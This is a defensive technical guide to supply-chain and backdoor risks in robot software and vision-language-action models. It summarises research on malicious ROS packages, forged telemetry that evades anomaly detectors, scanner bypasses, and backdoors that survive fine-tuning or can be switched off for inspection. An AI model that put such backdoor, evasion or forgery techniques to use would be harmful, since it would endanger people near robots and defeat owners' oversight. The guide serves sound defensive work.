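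Sakib and colleagues tested an attack through a malicious package on a QCar2, a small self-driving vehicle that followed a course with four stop signs. SROS2 was on, and the car had no general internet access. The package was a modified copy of the SROS2 tools from an unofficial distributor. Its commands worked as usual, but when the owner created the key store, it also sent copies of the new keys to the attacker, disguised as requests to look up internet addresses.

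Before the theft, the attacker's computer could not see any protected topics. With the stolen keys, it joined as a trusted node and published 60 false messages per second. A full-throttle command caused a high-speed crash. When the attacker reported that a stop sign was 5 metres away, the car failed to stop at the real sign, which was much closer.

Each result comes from a single trial, so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The attacker also needed a computer on the car's private network to collect the keys and send the false messages. Even so, the attack exposes a gap in the official advice to create keys away from the robot. It steals the keys on whichever computer creates them, so that computer needs verified packages even more than the robot does.

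Sakib and colleagues suggest that nodes should reject physically implausible values. This would not catch the false stop sign, since 5 metres is an ordinary distance. A check for sudden changes would be more likely to catch it, because a real sign doesn't jump away from an approaching car.

### When the official source is compromised

Getting packages only from the official source avoids unofficial distributors, but attackers can target the official source too. The ROS build farm is the set of servers that compile ROS packages. According to Sakib and colleagues, Open Robotics reported in 2019 that someone had compromised the farm through a flaw in Jenkins, the program that automates the builds. Open Robotics then urgently replaced the key that signs the packages.

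The signing key had to be replaced because apt accepts any package with a valid signature. An attacker with the key could have produced malicious packages that every ROS robot would accept. Replacing the key prevents this only on robots whose owners also remove the old one, and it doesn't remove malicious packages that are already installed. Signing and pinning packages (fixing their exact versions) are still worthwhile, but a valid signature shows only that the signer had the key.

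### Ready-made images from strangers

Many developers download a container image instead of installing ROS packages one by one. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, collected data on 4,429 ROS-related images from Docker, the most common container system. Images from verified publishers, such as the ROS and MoveIt projects, accounted for 89.8% of the 74.7 million downloads. The other 7.6 million downloads were of roughly 4,400 images from other publishers, an average of about 1,700 per image.

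The few official images are therefore a shared failure point for most users, while the rest get much less scrutiny. The same is true of source code. Of 5,322 ROS-related repositories on GitHub, 76 were official and more than 2,000 had fewer than five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Shen and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the unofficial images malicious, but that an attacker could plausibly distribute a malicious image this way.

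They then built an attack for such an image. The Linux environment variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra code library before its normal ones, and whoever makes an image can set this variable in advance. The attack's library intercepted each message just before ROS 2 published it, changed it and passed it on. SROS2 then signed and encrypted the false message as if it were genuine. The attack changed no ROS 2 files, so checking those files would not have revealed it.

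Shen and colleagues attacked a Franka robot arm doing a pick-and-place task. The attacker steered the real arm while the victim's screen showed a simulated arm carrying out the original task. They ran the attack 100 times with SROS2 and 100 times without it, and it succeeded every time.

They also tested whether four automatic detectors could spot the false joint data. Plain simulator output was too smooth to be convincing, so the full attack added small vibrations and kept position, speed and torque consistent with each other.

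| Detector | Plain simulator data that passed | Full attack data that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Values within normal limits | 97% | 98% |
| Speed matches change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Joints tremble together as on a real arm | 5% | 95% |
| Changes over time look like real hardware | 13% | 87% |

Three of the four detectors would stop most careless forgeries, so they are worth having. Against the full attack, those three caught 0%, 5% and 13%, and the fourth, the limits check, caught 2%. Even if no two detectors caught the same attack, all four together would catch only about 20%.

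The experiment used one arm and one task, and it assumed that the victim had no independent sensor watching the arm. The researchers forged only the final camera image of each task, because faking several live video streams was impractical. They propose putting a secure chip in the sensor to sign each reading before ordinary software can access it. An attacker could then still misdirect the arm but could no longer hide the movement.

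### Checking a real system

The first four tests below adapt exercises from the ROS 2 tutorials, including *Setting access controls*. These tests are best run with the motors disconnected.

| Test | Result if the protection works | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Start a listener with security off on another computer in the same network | It receives nothing | Security is off on the robot |
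| Start a node with the wrong path to its keys | It refuses to start | The strategy is not "Enforce" |
| Start a node with a topic that its permissions don't list | It refuses to start | Permissions are too broad, or not enforced |
| Add a space to a signed permission file, then start the node | It refuses to start | Nothing is checking the signature |
| Search the robot for the authority's private key | The key is not there | Anyone who copies the robot's disk can admit new nodes |
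| Revoke a spare node's certificate and reconnect it | The other nodes reject it | The revocation list is missing or out of date |

The listener test can give false reassurance, because a firewall or a different domain ID would also block the messages. The tester should first start the listener with a valid enclave and confirm that messages arrive. The tester should also read the governance file to see whether it requires encryption or only signing, and check whether a ROS 1 bridge is running.

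A robot could pass all of these tests with Shen and colleagues' library installed, since the library's messages carry valid signatures. To look for a hostile package, the owner can list every package and image that did not come from an official publisher and check the LD_PRELOAD setting of each running ROS process. An entry that nobody can explain is a good reason to stop the robot, though an empty setting doesn't prove the software is clean. The owner should also compare what the robot reports with what it does, using a camera that isn't connected to ROS or a person standing beside it. The owner should do this at unannounced times during normal work, because a hostile package could behave normally whenever it detects a test.

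## Loading models, environments and plug-ins safely

A model on a hub is a folder of files, some of which can be programs. When the owner of the SO-101 arm enters a policy's hub name, the software downloads the folder and loads what it needs. Like an installed package, code that runs during loading has the rights of the owner's account, so it can send commands to the motors before the policy first moves the arm. The code may be in the weights file, in a Python file beside it, or in a plug-in the owner installed weeks earlier.

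### Weights files that contain instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch's usual model files contain pickle data. A pickle file contains a short program for rebuilding the saved model, and Python runs this program when it loads the file. The program can call functions by name. A normal file uses this to create an array of the right size, for example, but an attacker can name a function that starts another program. The file can then rebuild a working model, so the owner sees nothing unusual. Pickle data can also arrive over a network, which is how the flaw in LeRobot's policy server arose.

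PyTorch's weights_only setting, now on by default, loads only weights and allows only functions from a fixed list, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Some models need functions that aren't on such lists. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loading rules blocked 15% of these. The quickest way to load a blocked model is to turn the setting off, which also allows any malicious code in the file to run.

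The *PickleBall* tool analyses the source code of the library behind a model to work out which functions a harmless model file would need, and sets its loading rules accordingly. In tests, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and rejected all the malicious ones. That is better than the best earlier loader, but owners would still have to find another way to load about one in five harmless models.

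Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, stores arrays of numbers and a header that describes them, with no instructions to run. LeRobot saves policies in this format. Hugging Face's *Adding a Policy* lists the contents of a published policy as a configuration file, a safetensors file and a description. Many other publishers have not switched. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) puts adoption across all models at 6.6%.

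### What safetensors leaves open

The safetensors format makes a model's weights safe to read, but not its configuration. Unit 42 found that libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple could run code hidden in the configuration. All three used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta, to create parts of a network by name. The developers expected the configuration to name only network parts, but Hydra would call any function named there, including one that runs programs. The Salesforce and Apple libraries were vulnerable even though they worked only with safetensors files.

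All three libraries now accept only approved names, and Unit 42 had found no real attacks by December 2025. Other libraries may have similar flaws. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Those libraries are worth checking, though using Hydra is not itself a flaw.

A safetensors file can also contain a backdoor, because a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers. Even files that contain no code can affect how a robot moves. LeRobot policies have processors, which convert sensor readings to the scale the network was trained on and convert its output back again. Hugging Face warns that a mismatch in this scaling ruins the results without producing an error message. If someone altered the scaling values, the arm could reach too far even though the policy's weights were unchanged.

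### Python files beside the weights

Standard libraries can't build every network design, so some publishers put the missing Python code in the model's repository. The option trust_remote_code=True lets a library download and run this code. Many robot policies don't need this code, and choosing one of them avoids the risk of running it.

Strands Robots, an AWS toolkit that lets AI agents control robots, blocks remote code by default. According to Strands Labs' *Security considerations*, a policy type that needs such code will not load until the owner sets an environment variable. The variable then covers every model loaded until the process ends. If the owner sets it for an NVIDIA policy and later loads a hobbyist's policy in the same session, any code in the hobbyist's repository can run without further approval. Putting the variable in the settings for every new terminal window turns the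 protection off permanently, so Strands Labs recommends setting it only for the command that needs it.

Strands Robots applies a second check when another machine in the fleet sends a robot a request to load a model. The model must come from an approved organisation, by default NVIDIA, Hugging Face or LeRobot. The guide describes this check only for requests from other machines, so it would not stop the hobbyist's policy in the example.

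LeRobot's consent requirement is narrower. Every simulation environment shared through EnvHub includes a Python file, usually env.py, that builds the simulated robot and its task. According to Hugging Face's *Environments*, trust_remote_code is off by default, and users must turn it on in each call that loads an environment.

A simulated environment can do harm even though no real arm moves, because env.py runs on the developer's computer. That computer may hold the training data, the password for the hub account and the policies that will go onto real robots. The environment also reports whether each attempt succeeded, so a hostile one could make a bad policy look good.

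Hugging Face's *Loading Environments from the Hub* advises users to read the code first, prefer well-known publishers and run untrusted code in a container or virtual machine. It also recommends pinning the environment to a commit, a saved state of the repository identified by a hash. EnvHub accepts a branch or tag instead, but the publisher can later point either at different code, so a user who reviewed the "main" branch may end up running code they haven't seen. The pin doesn't cover the extra packages an environment needs, which the user installs separately, so those need fixed versions too.

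### Plug-ins that load themselves

LeRobot plug-ins have no consent option like EnvHub's. According to the project page for version 0.7.0, which Hugging Face published in November 2026, LeRobot imports any installed package whose name begins with lerobot_robot_, lerobot_teleoperator_ or lerobot_camera_. (A teleoperator is a device for controlling the robot by hand.) Importing a Python package runs its code, so a malicious camera plug-in would presumably run even in a session that didn't use its camera.

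Policies have their own prefix, and Hugging Face added self-registering environment packages in version 0.6.0. The plug-in system now covers all five kinds of component. The owner consents only by installing the package, and may install it unintentionally, because pip also installs any other packages that a chosen package requires.

PyPI states on the same project page that it distributes packages and does not audit them. Some manufacturers don't distribute their plug-ins through PyPI. Trossen Robotics' *Use in Your Own Project* has users install the plug-in for its arms directly from the company's Git repository. The sample line doesn't specify a commit, so a first installation gets whatever the repository contains that day. When a manufacturer distributes a plug-in only through Git, a stranger may be able to register the obvious name on PyPI, so it's safer to copy the install command from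 the manufacturer's documentation than to guess the name.

Attackers can compromise even a legitimate package. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how attackers put crypto-mining malware into Ultralytics' package for YOLO, a family of object detectors. The malware was in the files that download and load models and ran before the model loaded, so a user who had carefully checked the model could still have run the malware.

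### What hub scans catch

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file at each commit, lists the functions that a pickle file calls, and shows results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. If the scans find nothing, the model gets a "Safe" label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face was the only hub in its comparison with active, documented scanning. PyTorch Hub ran Python code from repositories and had no protections of its own.

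*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* cites earlier work in which the detector MalHug found that 91 uploaded models and nine dataset scripts were malicious. Scanning is therefore worthwhile, but attackers can evade it. PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face relies on, checks for a list of dangerous functions. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* disclosed four flaws in it, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) later disclosed three more.

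Two of JFrog's three flaws arose because PickleScan and PyTorch read the same file differently. PickleScan stopped scanning certain irregular files, while PyTorch loaded them and ran their code. The third was a gap in how PickleScan matched names against its list, so it labelled a dangerous file merely "suspicious". JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and the maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason, which is sensible because an attacker may have caused the failure deliberately.

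Security companies disagree about whether a scanner should block known dangers or allow only known safe functions. JFrog favours blocking, because strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off. But a blocklist can't include an attack that nobody has thought of. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the company's allowlist scanner caught every malicious file in a test and passed 99% of the clean ones, which weakens JFrog's objection. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting code into clean ones, so the test is weak evidence of how Fickling would handle files designed to get past it. Both companies were also arguing for their own products.

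Weights-only loading may not stop every attack either. *ShadowPickle* (2026), a study of attacks that evade scanners, recommends that such loaders also check whether their Python environment has been altered.

### What developers do with flagged models

A warning on the hub helps only if it affects what people do when they load models. Nguyen and colleagues started with the 16,977 models listed as unsafe in January 2026 in Insights DB, Protect AI's public database. Protect AI's scanners had flagged them for code that could run during loading, hidden changes to the network's structure, or unsafe operations that run when someone uses the model. The researchers then searched GitHub for each model's exact name and Hugging Face for its derivatives and applications.

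| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Some of these mentions carry little risk, because the most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The next was a sentiment classifier, which appeared in 449 repositories and had 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Only four had switched to safetensors. Scanners had not checked most of the 24, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a derivative is safe.

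To see how developers load flagged models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They turned each file into a graph of how data moves through the program, marked the flagged model's name and searched for recurring structures. After they removed duplicates, 195 patterns remained. In some, the name went straight into a loading function. In others, it first passed through a variable or helper function, or the program loaded the model only under certain conditions, such as when no local copy existed. No pattern included a check of the model's origin or integrity, but the method finds common structures, so it could have missed checks used in only a few projects.

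The researchers also found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the flagged weakness. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard. That count probably overstates the danger somewhat, because current versions of PyTorch use the safe setting when a call leaves out weights_only. In 48 places, however, developers had explicitly turned on trust_remote_code.

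The study covers AI software in general, and none of the 16 frameworks it names is specifically for robots. The most common is Transformers, which LeRobot's π policies also use. The researchers counted names in code and did not confirm that any program had run a harmful model. The flagged models are not necessarily malicious. They include YOLO11 from Ultralytics' own account, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

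Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing the warning when a program requests the model. Many frameworks share a few download functions, so a warning added to those would reach developers who never visit the model's page.

### Abandoned account names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. When a user deletes an account, Hugging Face makes its name available again, as Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). A stranger can register the name, recreate the old address and upload different files. Every program that loads the model by name will then get the stranger's files.

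If an owner deletes an account without moving its models, loading them fails until someone else registers the name, which gives users some warning. Moving the models to a new account first is more dangerous, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address and programs keep working even after the owner deletes the old account. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

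Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their computers. When they deployed these models, they gained access to the environments running them, which on Vertex AI was a container with limited reach. Google now checks daily for models with missing publishers, but the researchers also found thousands of GitHub projects that used account names anyone could claim.

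A robot that downloads its policy by name at every start would load the attacker's version the next time it restarts. Pinning the original commit should prevent this, because the attacker's new repository would not contain that commit and the download would fail. Keeping a checked copy on the company's own server also protects the fleet if the original disappears.

### A loading procedure

This procedure combines the advice above for a policy or environment from outside the company:

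1. Find the address through the publisher's own website. If the hub redirects to another account, find out why.
2. List the repository's files before loading anything. Choose a safetensors version if there is one.
3. Read the scan results. Treat an error or a missing result as a failed scan.
4. Read every Python file and the list of required packages. If nobody on the team can judge the code, choose a model that doesn't need it.
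5. Write down the full commit hash and download that commit to the company's own storage.
6. Load the copy for the first time in a virtual machine with no network connection, no saved passwords and no robot attached. Keep weights_only on and trust_remote_code off.
7. If the model needs remote code, allow it for that one command, still inside the virtual machine.
8. Install the checked copy on the robot and stop the robot from downloading models itself.

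The owner should pin plug-in versions and regularly list all installed packages whose names begin with "lerobot". To test EnvHub's protection, the owner can upload an environment that only prints a line of text, then check that LeRobot refuses to load it with the default settings.

| Sign of failure | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The test environment prints its line | Something has turned trust_remote_code on |
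| A model that needs remote code loads in Strands Robots without an error | The environment variable is still set from earlier work |
| The pinned commit no longer exists at that address | The publisher rewrote the repository, or someone else has taken over the account name |
| Loading starts another program or tries to open a network connection | The model, its code or a plug-in is running unexpected commands |
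| A LeRobot plug-in appears that nobody remembers installing | Another package brought it in |
| A policy loads normally but moves the arm on the wrong scale | The processors don't match the weights |

The fourth sign is the most urgent, although some libraries open connections for ordinary reasons, such as checking for updates. If nobody can explain the activity, the owner should disconnect the computer and the robot. The owner should also reinstall the affected machine and use a different computer to replace every password and key that the account could read. Deleting the model is not enough, because its code may already have copied passwords or changed other files.

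## Testing a base model for inherited faults

The policy's weights can make the SO-101 misbehave even if the owner has followed every step of the loading procedure and the policy's files contain no code. The owner fine-tuned the weights from someone else's base model, so the policy may have inherited that model's mistakes and anything somebody planted in it. File scanners can't detect either, so the owner has to run the policy and watch what it does.

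### How a backdoor gets into the weights

A VLA usually has three main parts. A visual encoder converts the camera image into numbers that describe the scene, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head converts the result into movements. Training adjusts the VLA's weights until its movements are close to those in the demonstrations.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker can add demonstrations in which a trigger is visible and the arm does the wrong thing. Training then reduces the sum of two errors:

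error on normal demonstrations + λ × error on demonstrations with the trigger

The attacker chooses λ, which sets how much the trigger demonstrations count in training. The same weights produce both the normal and the triggered behaviour, and nothing in the file separates them. Because the attacker also trains the model to do its normal job, the model still passes ordinary task tests when the trigger is absent.

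Fine-tuning on clean recordings does not reliably remove a planted backdoor. If no blue mug appears in the recordings, the policy never makes the wrong movement during training, so there is no error to correct. Fine-tuning changes the weights and does not reinforce the backdoor, but the backdoor fades only if weight changes made for other reasons happen to disturb it.

### Planting the behaviour where fine-tuning changes little

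Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, designed INFUSE, a backdoor attack meant to survive fine-tuning. They assumed that the attacker controls a base model before its release but has no access to the owner's recordings or later training. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The visual encoder, the language model and the layer between them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head. They then trained the backdoor into these stable parts only, with a blue mug as the trigger.

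According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), developers usually freeze the visual encoder or train it only lightly to preserve what it learned from web images and save computation. An unchanged encoder is therefore normal and doesn't indicate tampering.

Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and then fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on clean data from the four standard LIBERO suites. They fine-tuned a third model, SpatialVLA, on a dataset of real robot recordings and tested it on four tasks in the simulator SimplerEnv, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They also tested a version of OpenVLA on a real Franka arm, where the tasks were to knock objects over, cover them with a towel and put them in a box. For comparison, they ran the same tests with an earlier attack, *BadVLA* (2025).

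| Test after clean fine-tuning | Normal model, success | INFUSE model, success without mug | INFUSE model, success with mug | INFUSE attack score | BadVLA attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

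The score after fine-tuning depended mostly on where the backdoor was in the model. It was 42.2% when the team trained the same behaviour into the whole of OpenVLA, and 10.8% when they trained it into the parts that change most.

Zhou and colleagues call these scores attack success rates, but they are not shares of trials. They come from a formula that the BadVLA researchers also used:

score = (1 − T / T₀) × (C / C₀), with a maximum of 100%

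T and C are the attacked model's success rates with and without the trigger, and T₀ and C₀ are the normal model's. In the knocking-over task on the Franka arm, the attacked model succeeded in 8% of trials with the mug and 44% without it, while the normal model succeeded in 45% and 46%. The score is therefore (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%. It measures how much of the robot's ability the trigger removes, but not whether the arm made a particular movement the attacker wanted.

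The 79.8% figure also makes the real-arm result look more dramatic than it is, because the normal model already failed about 70% of the time. The mug lowered average success from 28.3% to 5.3%, a large drop that people working with such an unreliable robot might still not notice.

An owner would struggle to detect INFUSE from the small drop it causes in normal performance. A tester would need roughly 3,300 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 96.4% to 95.0% at the usual 5% significance level. The drop for π0.5 is larger, and detecting it would take only about 240 trials of each model. Both comparisons require a clean copy of the same base model, and an owner who had one would not need the suspect copy.

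### Whether fine-tuning removes older backdoors

BadVLA first changes how the model processes images, so that adding the trigger to a scene greatly changes the internal numbers the model computes for it. The attacker then trains the rest of the model on clean data only, so the action head never learns to handle the numbers the trigger produces. As a result, when the trigger is present, the arm starts normally and gradually drifts off course.

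*BadVLA* also tested whether its backdoor survived fine-tuning. The researchers took a model with a backdoor from one LIBERO suite and fine-tuned it for another. Across the twelve combinations, the attack score after fine-tuning ranged from 71% to 100% and averaged 93%. Zhou and colleagues measured only 31.7% on the same suites.

The two studies prepared and fine-tuned their models differently, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA only works well if the attacker can influence the owner's fine-tuning. Another possible reason is that BadVLA depends on disrupting the action head, which fine-tuning changes a great deal. More thorough fine-tuning might train the action head to work correctly despite the disruption.

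A third attack gave a result between these two. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the trigger produced the planted movement in 86.4% of simulated runs before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 training steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Each figure comes from 500 runs. Task success without the trigger also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop was probably a general loss of skill. An owner therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, even one not designed to survive it.

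### How much control an attacker gets

A backdoor that makes a robot fail its task when a mug is in view is a nuisance, but one that makes it carry out a movement chosen by the attacker could hurt someone. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of attack on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, using the four LIBERO suites. They tested the models directly after the poisoned training, so their results don't show whether the backdoors would survive an owner's fine-tuning.

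| Backdoor and trigger | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, a red mug | The task fails | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| TabVLA, a red dot and the word "carefully" | The arm stops responding | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| BackdoorVLA, an object and the word "magic" | The arm carries out a whole sequence chosen by the attacker | 75% | 52% | 48% |

Li and colleagues designed BackdoorVLA because existing attacks could only disrupt or freeze a robot. It is the most worrying of the three attacks, and its lower figures partly reflect a stricter test. Li and colleagues warn that a measure like the one used for BadVLA counts every failure, including those the model would have had anyway. Without the trigger, SpatialVLA with the BackdoorVLA backdoor completed only 61% of tasks, so it would have scored 39% on that measure.

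Li and colleagues also tested TabVLA and BackdoorVLA on a real Franka arm running π0-fast, in evaluations of 200 trials. TabVLA succeeded 20% of the time, far less often than in simulation, and BackdoorVLA 50%, about as often as in simulation. Without the trigger, the BackdoorVLA model did its normal task correctly in 60% of trials. A backdoor can't make a robot more skilful than its policy allows, so planted sequences will probably become more reliable as VLAs improve.

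A word in an instruction can be a more effective trigger than an object. BackdoorVLA succeeded in 67% of simulated runs when the trigger was only the word, 46% when it was only the object and 58% when it was both. A tester who puts unusual objects on the table but always types the same instruction would miss the more effective trigger.

In all of these attacks, researchers planted the backdoors in their own copies of the models. The success rates show what a backdoor could do, but not how many published robot models contain one.

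### Backdoors with an off switch

A backdoor can also have a condition that keeps it inactive. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, planted several backdoors in SmolVLA, using two public datasets recorded on SO-100 arms. One activates only when the joint readings match a particular set, based on the arm's starting pose, and the instruction ends with a code word. A different code word keeps the arm's behaviour normal even with the same joint readings. Another version also needs a noise pattern in the camera image. An attacker who can edit the instructions could switch the backdoor off for an inspection and back on afterwards.

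The researchers tested on 100 recorded frames that they had kept out of training. These two versions produced the planted movement 63–71% of the time with the activating word and never with the suppressing word.

Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers, flagged only 1–18% of the triggered movements from the two switchable backdoors. It flagged 96–98% of those from State Backdoor, an older attack that also uses the starting pose. State Backdoor's movements were more than ten times further from normal ones, which makes them much easier to spot. The off switch probably doesn't explain the difference, because TabVLA has no off switch and Isolation Forest still flagged only 8–13% of its movements, which were also close to normal.

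Two other detectors still caught the switchable backdoors on the SO-100 data. One compares the overall spread of movements with and without the trigger, and the other gives the policy the same triggered input twice to see whether the bad movement returns. Both need inputs that contain the trigger, so they are of little use to a tester who doesn't know what the trigger is.

Syeda and Elmahallawy also filmed a real arm swerving away from an object and aborting its grasp, but they had scripted those movements. Their poisoned policy has not yet controlled a physical robot.

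### Images that mislead related models

An attacker can also exploit a shared base model without tampering with it, for example by using an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a model misread the scene. Designing a patch usually requires information from inside the model, such as which areas of the image influence it most. If the model is open, anyone can get this information by downloading the weights.

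In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) printed an 18-centimetre square patch and stood it in the workspace of a real arm running OpenVLA. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

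*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) found that a patch designed on a public base model can also work on policies that owners have fine-tuned from it. Its patches, designed on OpenVLA-7B, almost completely disabled a policy from the OpenVLA-oft family, which descends from that model. They also worked on four other OpenVLA-oft policies, each fine-tuned on a different LIBERO suite. An attacker can therefore target an owner's policy with access only to the public model it came from.

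These results are weaker evidence about a robot with a different base model. Li and colleagues also ran patch attacks on all three of their models. With the TMA patch, OpenVLA failed every task, SpatialVLA failed 55% and π0-fast failed 25%. The patch may have caused hardly any of the π0-fast failures, because their π0-fast models with the BackdoorVLA backdoor failed 22–25% of tasks when no trigger was present. Their test on the real arm has the same problem, because tasks failed 42.5% of the time with the patch and the BackdoorVLA model failed 40% of the time without any trigger.

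Wang and colleagues also attacked Hume, a VLA with a different design, and it failed 82–86% of simulated tasks, but they appear to have computed new patches for it. Using two unrelated base models may therefore force an attacker to design two patches. This is only modest protection, because computing a patch for OpenVLA took about 50 seconds on one data-centre graphics card.

### Defences during operation

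Testing may not reveal a trigger, so some researchers try to detect it when it appears. Simple treatments of the camera image have worked badly. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *TMT* (2026) instead monitor the model's internal values while the robot works.

| Defence | Attack | Result | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the image or adding noise | INFUSE | Attack score stayed at 87.5% or higher | Simulation |
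| Resetting a fifth of the model's modules | INFUSE | Attack score stayed at 90.4% | Simulation |
| A language model that screens instructions | BackdoorVLA | Planted sequence fell from 75% to 55% of runs | Simulation |
| TrustVLA | BadVLA | Attack success fell from 100% to 7% | Simulation |
| TMT | BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA | Detected 100%, 83% and 74% of runs with the trigger | Simulation, plus a separate test on a real arm |

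TrustVLA first records the policy's internal numbers during ordinary runs. When the numbers become abnormal, it hides small areas of the image one at a time. If hiding an area brings the numbers back to normal, TrustVLA paints over that area and lets the policy continue. In simulation, the robot usually then finished its task.

This approach relies on the trigger covering only a small part of the image. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not recover if the trigger is a colour filter over the whole image or part of an object the robot needs for the task. In those cases, they want the system to stop safely. TrustVLA is designed only for visual triggers, not for others such as a code word or a starting pose.

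TMT learns from trigger-free runs how the network's internal numbers normally look and how they change from layer to layer, and it raises an alarm when either pattern breaks. The researchers trained it on three tasks and tested it on others, which is realistic because robots get new jobs. GoBA, which uses a physical object to send the robot after a different goal, was one of the harder attacks to detect. TMT also raised false alarms in 8.6% of ordinary runs with that model, compared with less than 1% for the other two attacks. An operator whose robot stopped without cause in 8.6% of tasks would soon be tempted to switch the detector off.

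TMT is the only defence in the table tested on a physical robot. On a WidowX AI arm running π0.5, it detected every triggered run in four tasks and raised no false alarms. *TMT* also describes how to retrain the policy to ignore the trigger. After retraining, the robot completed 92–96% of tasks with the trigger present. The retraining needs scenes that contain the trigger, so the owner must find the trigger first.

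### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose the owner runs 300 trials before approving the arm, and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.00994, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

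If 1,000 robots each pick up 100 objects a day, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures a day. The 300 trials without a failure can't rule out that rate.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work. If the same cube is in the same spot under the same lamp every time, 300 trials provide little more information than a handful. Varying the light, the objects and their positions makes the limit more meaningful, but only for the range of conditions tested.

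A trigger breaks this assumption completely. Suppose it always causes a failure, and that the owner's trials are a random sample of everyday scenes:

| How often the trigger appears in everyday scenes | Chance that 300 trials miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 scene in 100 | 5% |
| 1 scene in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 scene in 10,000 | 97% |
| Only when the attacker brings it | 100% |

More trials help with the first three rows but not with the last. A sensible attacker would choose a rare trigger, because a common one would reveal the backdoor.

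The owner can search for triggers by adding objects to the scene. This takes few trials on a reliable robot. If an arm normally succeeds 95% of the time but only 5% with the trigger, three tries per object are enough. The trigger would cause three failures in a row 86% of the time, and a harmless object would do so about once in 8,000 cases. The Franka arm in the INFUSE test succeeded 28% of the time, so it would fail three times in a row with a harmless object 37% of the time. To detect a drop to 5% on that arm, the owner would need about 40 trials with each object and 40 without.

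Searching for a trigger becomes impractical when the trigger may combine several conditions. With 200 objects, 50 phrases and 20 starting poses, there are 200,000 combinations. Testing each combination once, for one minute, would take 139 days without a break, and the trigger might still not be among them.

### A practical test plan

Testing is still worth doing, because it finds ordinary inherited mistakes and the more careless backdoors. For the SO-101, a reasonable plan would be:

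1. Test the fine-tuned policy in the room where it will work. Vary the lighting, positions and starting pose, and report the number of trials alongside the failure rate.
2. Add objects from the workplace one at a time, including things that visitors might carry, such as mugs and phones. Repeat some trials with differently worded instructions.
3. Record the joint movements as well as the result. An arm could swerve towards a person, return and still complete the task.
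4. Place a printed adversarial patch in view, preferably one designed on the policy's public base model. Keep the motors at low speed and people out of reach.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the base model or the fine-tuning settings change.
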